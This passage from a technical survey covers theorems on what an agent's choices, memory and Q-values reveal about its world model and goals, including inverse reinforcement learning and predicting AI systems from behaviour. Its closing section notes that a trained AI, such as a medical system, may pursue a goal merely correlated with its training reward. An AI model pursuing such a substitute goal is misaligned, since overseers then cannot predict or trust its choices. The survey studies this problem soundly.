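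Bets against lotteries with known odds reveal the number. Suppose the robot saw the hall, followed the light, and then its eye failed, so the chance that it is at the charger is 0.8. The outsider offers it ten choices between betting on the charger and taking a lottery ticket. The tickets win with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A competent robot prefers the bet on the charger to the first eight tickets and takes the other two, so the outsider's estimate is 8/10. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the bound gives a typical error of about 0.11. The outsider can repeat the procedure for any history and any test. With stronger assumptions, mainly that the predictions change by linear rules after each action and observation, Nayebi recovers those rules too.

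### What the agent has to remember

The results so far in this section are about an agent's choices, whereas Nayebi's memory theorem is about what the agent stores. In the first section's example of that theorem, a robot merges two histories that give it chances of 0.8 and 0.3 of being at the charger. Its average regret over the two is 0.29 if it always bets on the charger and 0.375 if it always bets on the hall. Randomising doesn't help, because any mixture of the two bets has an average regret between these figures.

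The theorem applies this reasoning to an agent's average regret over pairs of histories that end with the same observation. Suppose some test has a chance of at least 1/2 + γ after one history in a pair and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. If the agent's memory merges the two histories, its average regret on that test is at least c/2, with the same c as before. In the example γ is 0.2, so c/2 is 0.29, which equals the robot's regret with its better bet. If the agent merges such histories in a fraction *m* of the cases the evaluation samples, its overall regret is at least mc/2. With this γ, an agent whose average regret is 0.01 can merge such histories in at most 3.5% of cases.

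The robot's last observation is the same in both histories, because its eye shows nothing either way. If it bets differently, the difference must come from something it has carried over from earlier, so its internal state must differ between the two histories, whatever the robot is made of. The recovery theorems don't imply this. Cifuentes's blindfolded robot needs no memory of where it has been, because after its first step it only wanders. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explicitly shifts its analysis from the mapping between tasks and policies to the mapping between histories and memory.

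Nayebi calls the required memory "belief-like", but bare labels for the memory states would be enough, as they were in Wentworth's repaired good regulator theorem, a precursor of this result. A complete recording of everything the robot had seen would also be enough. Wentworth excluded such recordings by assuming a perfect regulator and minimal storage. Nayebi needs neither assumption, but the result gives only a lower limit on what the memory distinguishes.

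Even this limit depends on the tests. If the robot's only goal is to be at the charger on the next step, following the light is best from both the hall (0.8 against 0.5) and the charger (0.9 against 0.3). The robot does just as well without knowing where it is, so it has no need to remember. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out when hidden states matter. With two actions, an agent that can't see the state does worse than one that can if and only if each action has some chance of being strictly better.

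When hidden states do matter, a good choice may still require much less than a full belief state. Meng and colleagues consider an agent that picks one of two actions, each of which sends an object to an uncertain point on a plane. The agent tries to minimise the expected squared distance between that point and a goal. To choose as well as its observations allow, for any goal on the plane, it needs only three numbers and doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden state. Two are the coordinates of the difference between the actions' average landing points, and the third is the difference between their average squared distances from the origin. Meng and colleagues also prove that, if the histories and goals are varied enough, no smaller set of numbers is sufficient when the difference in expected squared distance to the goal must be computed as a dot product of those numbers with features of the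 goal.

### Modules and matching memories

Nayebi draws several further conclusions from the memory theorem, each with an extra assumption about the tests or the agent. One concerns *modularity*. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about the charger and questions about the cleaner. If an agent has low average regret over all the tests, its memory must preserve the important distinctions within each block, though this requirement is weaker for blocks that come up rarely. With an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.2, an agent could merge all the histories in a block that makes up 1% of the tests without breaking the bound.

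Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The theorem doesn't imply that the robot has one part for remembering whether the charger is in the hall and another for remembering whether the cleaner came, since a single memory cell with four states can store both facts. It therefore gives little support to the idea in the agent-structure conjecture that a model, a search process and a goal should be separate components.

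Similarly, when the environment switches between hidden regimes that reverse the best bet on the same test, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares this tracked variable to a mood that affects behaviour across many tasks, but explicitly makes no claim about what the agent feels.

One corollary is that two capable agents will have matching memories. If both have vanishing regret on the same tests, they must group histories in the same way, so each memory state of one agent corresponds to exactly one of the other's. This requires two more assumptions. The first is that neither agent makes any distinction beyond those needed for confident bets. The second is that whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, some test has opposite confident answers after them. This excludes pairs of histories where every difference is between a clear answer and a near toss-up.

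With these assumptions the proof is short. Low regret prevents each memory from being too coarse, and the first assumption prevents it from being too fine, so only one grouping is left. But low regret doesn't imply the first assumption. An agent that also remembers the colour of the cleaner's coat would bet just as well, and its memory wouldn't match. Nayebi suggests that the corollary might help explain why networks trained on increasingly general tasks come to resemble each other and parts of the brain. That explanation would also need a reason to expect trained networks to discard information they don't need.

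### Competence at some actions only

Most agents are competent with only some of the actions open to them. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychological term *affordance* for a combination of state and action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, a robot has an affordance for picking up a block when its hand is next to the block, but not when its hand is across the room. A *partial world model* predicts only the results of afforded actions.

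Khetarpal and colleagues prove that an outsider can recover such a model from a competent agent that doesn't randomise. They also soften the regret condition, so that the agent's absolute regret may exceed a limit ζ on a randomly drawn goal with a probability of up to δ. With 1,000 tries, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error in the recovered probability has a characteristic size of 0.017. The chance that it exceeds 0.027 is less than one in 2,000.

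This strong guarantee assumes that the agent's failures on different goals are independent. An agent with a false belief about a probability fails on neighbouring questions together, so the proof does not cover it. Suppose the true value is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.35. In a test with 1,000 tries, it will choose wrongly for every k from about 300 to 350 and correctly for the rest. It fails on only about 5% of these questions, but the outsider's estimate is wrong by 0.05. Under the theorem's assumption, the chance of such an error would be less than one in a billion.

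A partial model can also make search faster. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, and the robot has 100 actions available, ten of which the scene affords. Random trial takes 10 billion attempts on average with all 100 actions and 100,000 with only those ten. But the search never succeeds if the model leaves out an action the task needs, so Khetarpal and colleagues give the excluded actions a small probability and adjust it automatically. For sequences of five actions, this takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as the best fixed probability would.

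The test used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close to each other. A language model predicted what each action would do. In the partial version, the language model first listed the actions that the scene allowed, and the search considered only those. Each search was limited to four simulated attempts, and the results are averages over four runs.

| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
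|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steps to finish the task | Not finished in 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Reward in the test environment | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | Reward in the test environment | −0.84 | 0.21 |

With seven blocks, the partial model's results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.62). Given a perfect list of afforded actions for the three-block task, the robot finished in two steps and needed about 16 calls to the language model instead of 43.

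These experiments support the claim about search but don't test the recovery theorem, because nobody extracted a model from the robot's policy. The researchers supplied the partial model themselves in a prompt, which included the rule that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

### Certifying single transitions

Lu and colleagues ask which transitions an agent can be trusted to know. Someone who wants a robot to unlock a door needs to know that it understands keys and locks, but may not care if it is wrong about the rest of the building. Lu and colleagues use goals whose best chance of success depends on just one transition probability, and examine the agent's answers for each transition separately.

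Their questions are slightly different from the earlier ones. For n tries, the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. Exactly r is the likelier when P is below (r + 1)/(n + 1). With ten tries and P = 0.3, exactly three successes have a probability of 0.27 and exactly four have 0.20, so an optimal robot first prefers the smaller number at r = 3. The outsider's estimate is then 3.5/11, or 0.32. If the agent's proportional regret on these goals is at most δ, with δ below 1/2, the error is at most

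1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3, 100 tries and δ = 0.01, this gives 0.007, compared with 0.046 from the original theorem. But the second term doesn't depend on n, so with δ = 0.1 the new bound never falls below 0.026, while the original bound goes to zero as n grows. This happens because "exactly r" and "exactly r + 1" have similar chances over a wide range of r, so even a small permitted regret allows many wrong choices. The new test is better for very accurate agents and short goals, and the old one is better for less accurate agents and very long goals.

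A transition is certified if the agent's answers are consistent with the true probability, which the tester must supply. Lu and colleagues tried this on ten agents, each of which had learned from 4,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The share of transitions certified fell as the test became stricter.

| Regret limit δ | Passed with 25 tries | Passed with 100 tries | Passed with 400 tries |
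|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |

For the transitions that passed with 100 tries and δ = 0.01, the new bound was on average 0.0035 above the actual error, and the original bound was 0.053 above it. The results from an Atari-based environment with 100 states are harder to interpret, because the reported mean error for δ = 0.01 rose from 0.028 with ten tries to 0.053 with 100. The theorem limits the error to 0.008 for transitions that pass with 100 tries, so the reported mean probably includes transitions that did not pass.

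Lu and colleagues also used a maze with 625 states, where they put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent planned with a model estimated from its own experience, so the result shows only that certification can find the accurate parts of a model the agent already has.

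## How much an agent with few goals reveals about its world

A robot vacuum that only ever returns to its charger can't be queried about hundreds of other goals, but an observer who knows its one goal can still learn something about its surroundings from which way it turns. Harwood and colleagues calculate that in an environment with n states and m actions, a policy that is optimal for a single reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition function. This assumes the observer starts out considering every possible environment equally likely.

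The goal is a *reward function*, which gives each state a number, such as 1 for the charger and 0 for the hall. The result holds whether the agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its average reward per step, or a *discounted* total, in which each step counts for a little less than the one before. It also holds for every reward function that doesn't give every state the same number. The agent sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random, so there are m^n possible policies.

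### Two bits in the two-state world

Suppose the observer knows that the robot wants to be at the charger, but knows none of the four probabilities in the two-state world. Each could be anything from 0 to 1. The best policy always takes the action more likely to lead to the charger. The robot follows the light from both states, so the observer concludes that the light is more likely than the wall to lead to the charger, both from the hall and from the charger itself. Each of these conclusions had an even chance of being true, so only a quarter of the possible environments remain. Each halving of the possibilities corresponds to one bit, so the policy provides two bits, as the formula gives for n = 2 and m = 2. The other three policies would each have left a different quarter.

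These two bits improve the observer's estimates only a little. Before watching the robot, the observer's best estimate of every probability is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.29. Afterwards, the best estimates in both states are 0.67 for the light and 0.33 for the wall, with a typical error of 0.24. The true values are 0.8 and 0.5 in the hall, and 0.9 and 0.3 at the charger. Specifying all four to the nearest hundredth would take about 27 bits, and exact values would take infinitely many. In larger worlds, the policy reveals an even smaller share of the information needed. With 20 states and five actions, an optimal policy carries about 46 bits, but the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities.

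A second goal may reveal nothing new. If someone now rewards the robot for being in the hall, it will follow the wall from both states, which the observer could already have predicted. Every reward function in this world favours one state or the other, so no number of them reveals more than the same two bits. The bets on counts of successes that Richens and colleagues use can reveal more.

### Why every policy gets an equal share

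The proof first shows that almost every environment has only one optimal policy. In the two-state world, two policies tie only if the light and the wall have exactly the same effect in some state, which has probability zero. For the general case, Harwood and colleagues treat the difference in reward between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is *analytic*, meaning that near every point a power series gives its value. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so one environment in which the two policies earn different rewards is enough to show that they tie in almost no environment.

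Such an environment can be built around any state in which the two policies act differently. In that state, the first policy's action leads to the most rewarding state with certainty. Every other action there, and every action in the other states, leads to all states with equal probability. The first policy then collects more reward than the second.

The second step shows that each policy is optimal in the same volume of environments. If always following the light is best in some environment, and we exchange the effects of the light and the wall at the charger only, the best policy becomes following the light from the hall and the wall from the charger. This exchange pairs each environment where the first policy is optimal with one where the second is, and it preserves volume because it only swaps coordinates. Similar exchanges work for every pair of policies, so the m^n policies divide the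 space of environments into m^n parts of equal volume. Learning which part contains the real environment therefore gives log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

The exchange works because the reward depends only on the states that the agent visits. If following the wall used more battery and the reward reflected that, following the light would be optimal in more than its share of environments. The theorem also does not cover goals that specify a sequence of actions, such as those of Richens and colleagues.

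### What the number depends on

An observer can learn at most n log₂ m bits about the environment from the policy, because that many bits are enough to specify one of m^n policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that this limit holds whatever the observer believes beforehand. Because the environment determines the optimal policy, the information the policy carries about the environment equals the observer's initial uncertainty about the policy.

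| What the observer believes about the two-state world beforehand | Bits that the policy carries |
|---|---|
| Every environment is equally likely | 2 |
| Either the light is better in both states or the wall is, with equal chances | 1 |
| The light has a 90% chance of being better in each state, independently | 0.94 |
| The light is certainly better in both states | 0 |

The robot is the same in all four rows. Someone who has noticed that the lamp hangs above the charger learns almost nothing from seeing the robot follow the light. So the number measures how much a particular observer would learn from the policy, and depends on the observer as well as the robot. An observer gains the full n log₂ m bits only if, beforehand, they considered every policy equally likely to be optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that this condition holds for any prior density over environments, such as the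 uniform one, that stays the same when we relabel the actions in any state.

Mistakes reduce the information that the robot's policy carries about its world. Suppose the robot chooses correctly unless the two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, in which case it tosses a coin once and sticks with the result. Its choice in each state then carries 0.81 bits, so the two choices carry 1.62 bits in all. Limited sight also reduces the information. A blindfolded robot without memory must take the same action in both states, so it has only two possible policies, which can carry at most one bit. Harwood and colleagues prove nothing about either case. They list agents that are nearly optimal, act at random, have a memory or see only part of the state as subjects for future work.

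They are also careful about the term "world model". When the paper first appeared, in February 2026, its title was *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. The title of the July version refers to mutual information instead, and the abstract puts "implicit world model" in quotation marks. This caution is sensible because one of Braitenberg's vehicles, with its light sensors wired straight to its motors, could follow the light from both states and would carry the same two bits.

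### What the controller knows about the present state

An older theorem measures a different kind of knowledge. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much a controller must know about the current state of a system to make its next state more predictable. They compared *open-loop* controllers, which act without any information about the state, with *closed-loop* controllers, which have some. Their bound is

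H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

X and X′ are the states before and after the controller acts, C is its action, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that any open-loop controller can achieve. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about X. Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

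In the example of the regulator that had to track a number S from 0 to 3, the outcome was S + R, starting again at 0 after 3. Without information about S, each action only rearranges the four outcomes, so ΔH_open is zero. A regulator that holds the outcome at 0 removes two bits of entropy, so its actions must carry two bits of information about S. A regulator that has only one bit, whether S is odd or even, can at best confine the outcome to two values. The permanently closed valve removes all the uncertainty about the flow without any information about the pressure. The best open-loop reduction there is already the full two bits, so the theorem correctly requires no information.

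A longer paper by the same researchers, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Whenever a closed-loop controller takes one particular action, it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always takes that action would do, except that it faces only a selected group of states. It can't reduce the entropy of that group by more than ΔH_open. Averaging over all the actions leaves I(X; C) as the only possible source of further entropy reduction.

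The bound can be loose, because ΔH_open is the best result over every possible starting distribution. *Proof Explained* describes a device that holds a random string of five bits and accepts a guess. If the guess is right, the string becomes all zeros, and otherwise it stays the same. A blind guesser can remove at most one bit of entropy, when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. A guesser that sees the first four bits removes 2.17 bits from a uniformly random string. The theorem guarantees only that this guesser has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, but it actually has four.

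Under the theorem, any predictable outcome also counts as equally good, as it did for Conant and Ashby. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, a more general class of objectives. A limit more relevant to world models is that the guesser succeeds partly because its strategy suits the device, and the bound does not measure this. *Proof Explained* therefore calls for a similar theorem about knowledge of the dynamics. Harwood and colleagues measure that knowledge for an agent that already sees the state perfectly.

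### Reading a model from Q-values

An observer who can look inside an agent may learn much more from one goal. Many agents that learn without an explicit model estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The *Bellman equation* relates these values to the transition function:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)].

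The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Here r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, V(s′) is the Q-value of the action the agent would take there, and γ is the *discount factor*, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends at the charger and γ is 0.5. If it has learned its Q-values perfectly, they are these.

| State | Q-value of following the light | Q-value of following the wall |
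|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.68 | 1.37 |
| Charger | 1.79 | 1.16 |

Arriving at the charger is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.79, or 1.895, and arriving in the hall is worth 0.5 × 1.68, or 0.84. Following the wall from the hall is worth 1.37, so the chance p that it leads to the charger satisfies 1.895p + 0.84(1 − p) = 1.37, which gives p = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 for the other three probabilities. The four action values are therefore enough to calculate the whole transition function, but the robot's actions show only that 1.68 is more than 1.37 and 1.79 is more than 1.16.

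One goal is enough here because each combination of state and action has only one unknown probability. With n states, each combination has n − 1 unknowns, and each goal supplies one equation. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that n goals are enough for almost all choices of reward. Four goals are enough for a robot whose every move leads to one of at most five known places. If the environment is deterministic, one goal is enough for almost any reward, because the outsider only has to find the next state whose value matches.

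The exceptions include some very common rewards. If a maze rewards only arrival at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so moves to two equally distant squares have the same Q-value. Adding a little random noise to the reward of each square removes these ties. An earlier paper, *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025), also examined how to infer an environment's dynamics from learned values.

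Letcher and colleagues extract a model in practice by reversing Q-learning, which adjusts Q-values until they fit the Bellman equation for a fixed environment. Their method, *P-learning*, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until it fits the equation. When several models fit equally well, the basic version returns the one closest to the outsider's starting guess, so part of the result comes from that guess rather than from the agent.

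This is better evidence about an agent's internal workings than its choices are, because the agent stores the Q-values and uses them to act. But the robot in the example stores four expected rewards and no transition probabilities. It picks the action with the higher expected reward without predicting where either action leads. Q-values can also take more space than a model. Letcher and colleagues cite families of environments where the smallest circuit for the transition function is exponentially smaller than the smallest circuit for the optimal Q-values. In such environments, a tight limit on size would favour storing a model, if the agent had time to plan with it.

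### An arm trained on four targets

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. They trained a Q-learning agent on four targets, one in each compass direction, and rewarded it only for the position of the fingertip. Their theorem for this type of reward requires targets that cover the whole space, so it did not apply here.

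The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. This may be because small errors at each step add up in a long-run total, while P-learning compares values only one step apart.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. One had to reach a point twice as far away as any training target, another to put the joints at particular angles, and the third to reach a particular speed of rotation. All three did nearly as well as the best possible policy when tested on the real simulator. Letcher and colleagues call this a hidden capability of the original agent. The agent did contain the information needed, but it could not reach a target speed by itself. That required extracting the model and training a new policy in it.

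Agents with different goals can also yield nearly the same model. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the researchers trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the truth. This suggests they shared mistakes, which may have come from the training or extraction method.

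On Reacher, Letcher and colleagues also varied the width and depth of the agent's network and ran each version ten times. Agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. But the agents differed in network size, so larger networks may have improved both reward and model accuracy. The result also comes from one simulated arm that moves without randomness. In smaller grid worlds, the method needed one goal when moves were certain, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport. The researchers have not tried the method on very large finite environments, and their theory leaves out agents that see only part of the state or never learn Q-values.

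## Whether behaviour shows that an agent has goals, and which

The theorems that recover a world model assume that the outsider knows the agent's goal. An outsider who is wrong about the goal recovers the wrong model. For example, the robot that looks for its charger in the hall or the study might value finding it in the study one and a half times as much as finding it in the hall. It would then search the hall only if the chance that the charger is there is above 0.6, rather than 0.5. After a forced visit from the cleaner, the true chance is 0.9, so the robot switches to the study when the probability that the manager moves the charger there reaches 1/3, rather than 4/9. An outsider who assumes that the robot values the rooms equally would calculate from this switching point that the chance after a visit is 0.75. A robot that did value the rooms equally but wrongly believed that the chance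 was 0.75 would switch at the same point.

Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions. In this example, it is enough to assume that the robot plans well and believes what the manager tells it. She can then place the charger herself and announce the odds. The robot switches at 0.6, which shows its preference for the study.

### Acting as if

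Decision theorists have long known how to derive beliefs and goals from consistent choices. The best-known result is the *representation theorem* that Leonard Savage published in 1954. It uses a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts that assign a consequence to each state, and an agent's preferences among the acts (Gaifman and Liu, *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*). If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

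An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern takes the probabilities as given and needs only four axioms. The axioms are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences contain no cycles, that small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

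The probabilities that Savage's theorem derives from an agent's choices depend on an assumption about value. Suppose a robot's choices among bets fit a probability of 0.8 that the charger is in the hall, with each prize worth the same wherever the charger is. The same choices fit a probability of 0.5 equally well if every prize is worth four times as much when the charger is in the hall, because both descriptions rank every possible bet in the same order. The theorem gives the first description because it requires that a prize's utility not depend on the state, which here is the charger's location.

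Even if the theorem gave a unique description of an agent's beliefs and desires, the agent might not actually have them. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps Holmes's own preferences among acts. The theorem would describe him exactly as before, although he would no longer be acting on what he believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the theorem allows such cases, but reply that the best explanation of an agent's orderly preferences is still that it has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns to it.

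That reply is somewhat convincing for a person with rich and varied preferences, but not for a robot that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between following the light and following the wall. If we read the coin tosses as indifference, the robot ranks all lotteries equally and so satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It therefore acts as if it maximised expected utility, with a utility function that gives everything the same value, even though the only thing inside it that makes the choice is a coin.

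The same trick works for any behaviour if the utility function can depend on the agent's actions. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, restates the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's example of a creature that twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. So saying that a system maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour unless we limit what the function may depend on. In the two-state world, any reward that depends only on the robot's location and isn't constant favours following the light from both states or the wall from both. A robot that follows the light from the hall and the wall from the charger fits no such reward, and neither does the coin-tosser.

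Grace argues that consistency still creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Levine notes, for example, that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer. But as with the coherence theorems, we have to assume that competition removes such agents.

### Inferring the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. They called degeneracy a key issue, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

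Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reasons that behaviour can fail to identify an agent's reward function. One is that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Another is that doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. They call these two problems *representational* and consider them superficial, since a constant reward is plausible only for an agent that might do anything, and the other changes only alter the scale on which reward is measured.

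The third cause is that the agent has not faced a choice that would distinguish two real alternatives. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding and the agent passes through it when that requires no detour. They call this *experimental* unidentifiability, because a new experiment can remove it. If an experimenter adds walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y within four, and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding.

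All of this assumes that the agent plans well.

### The robot that always turns left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the agent is rational. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfect, biased, or perverse.

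Suppose a robot turns left at every junction. Three of the pairs that produce this behaviour are below.

| Reward | Planner | Behaviour now | Behaviour with a good planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | Chooses the best option | Left | Left |
| Right is better | Chooses the worst option | Left | Right |
| Both are the same | Ignores the reward and turns left | Left | Either |

The last column shows why it matters which pair is right. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the robot stays as it is, but they differ on what would happen if its planning improved and on how to help it.

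Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Watching the agent for longer would not identify its reward, since they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Testing it in new environments would not help either, because a planner that minimises the reversed reward makes the same choices everywhere as one that maximises the original.

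A helper that doesn't know the robot's preferences can serve it badly. Suppose the helper can carry the robot left or right, and being on its preferred side is worth 1 to the robot. If the helper always goes left, the robot might lose the whole 1. If the helper tosses a coin, the robot loses half on average, whichever side it prefers. No strategy has a better worst case, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that the worst-case loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

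### Whether simplicity chooses the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. Each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner that turns it into behaviour, and they measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

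Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy. If the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits, no pair can be much shorter. Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer. In one, the planner ignores the reward and follows the policy, which is built into it. In another, the reward function gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward. Each pair needs only the million bits and a few extra instructions, so both are among the simplest available.

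Reversing both parts of a pair also adds almost nothing to its length. For the left-turning robot, "choose the highest; left is 1, right is 0" and "choose the lowest; left is 0, right is 1" are equally long, so we can't determine whether the robot likes or hates turning left by preferring shorter programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair a sensible person would give is much more complicated than the absurd ones. Their first reason is that a sensible pair has to separate a person's mistakes from their tastes in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair would have to specify both the effect and this difference. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are mistakes. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked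 for a simple way to separate mistakes from tastes and have not found one.

These reasons are weaker than the rest of the argument. A sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, but its program need not be longer. A short program that computes the positions of the planets also determines where they would have gone if the Sun had been heavier. A table of observed positions does not, although it is far longer than the program. A goal and a set of biases might likewise be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, since they start from the policy and add instructions. Even then, the reversed pair would be about as short as the sensible one, so the argument from reversal still holds.

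Another possible reply is to count an explanation's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because it is about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. This excludes the three standard absurd pairs, but one could build others that use one absurd pair in half of all situations and a second in the rest.

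People still judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. When a man walks into a glass door, nobody thinks he wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these *normative assumptions* don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few would be enough. For many purposes a weak assumption will do. For example, assuming that the robot isn't perverse rules out the second row of the table.

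### What several environments reveal

An observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly can work out its goals from its behaviour in a few well-chosen environments. Amin and Singh give a procedure for doing this when the experimenter can change everything about the agent's environment except the set of states.

Suppose there are 100 states. The experimenter builds an environment that groups them into pairs, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair it values more. Each later environment pairs only the states preferred in the one before, so the experimenter can identify the state the agent values most with seven environments. Identifying the one it values least takes another seven.

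The experimenter then gives the best state a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and offers the agent a choice in each of the other 98 states. The agent can stay where it is for good, or take a gamble that moves it permanently to the best state with some known probability and otherwise to the worst. If the robot would rather stay in the hall than take a 50% chance of the best state, but accepts a 75% chance, the hall is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. The experimenter can adjust the odds for all of these states at once, so six more environments determine every value to within 0.01. That makes 20 environments in all, and the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

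Real experimenters have less power than this. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. When only a restricted set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose choosing each one to rule out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, and aims for what the observer learns to carry over to new tasks.

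### What an observer can predict anyway

Someone responsible for an AI system may care more about predicting what it will do in a new environment than about identifying its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far observed behaviour determines this. They assume that the system acts on a causal model of the world, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed, and that it maximises an outcome observers can measure.

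Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed environment, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. At that blood pressure, all the original patients recovered with treatment 1 and half recovered with treatment 0. As a share of the whole population, that is 40% against 20%, a lead of 0.2 for treatment 1.

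Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at the new blood pressure. They might all do better on treatment 1, or all do better on treatment 0, so the lead the system assigns to treatment 1 could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose. If 90% of the patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same lead of 0.2 among them, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could predict treatment 1.

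Weaker assumptions about the system's beliefs or goal widen the range.

| What the observer assumes | Possible lead of treatment 1, in the system's view |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, and the goal is recovery as measured | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Beliefs slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| A different goal that agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
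| A goal with no known relation to recovery | −1 to 1 |

The third row is the most relevant to whether behaviour reveals goals. The system may have come to pursue something that was merely correlated with recovery during training. Levine stresses that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially once its environment changes. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can still set limits without knowing how the two goals relate in the new environment. But the observer needs to know how closely the goals matched in the training environment, which they can't learn from behaviour.

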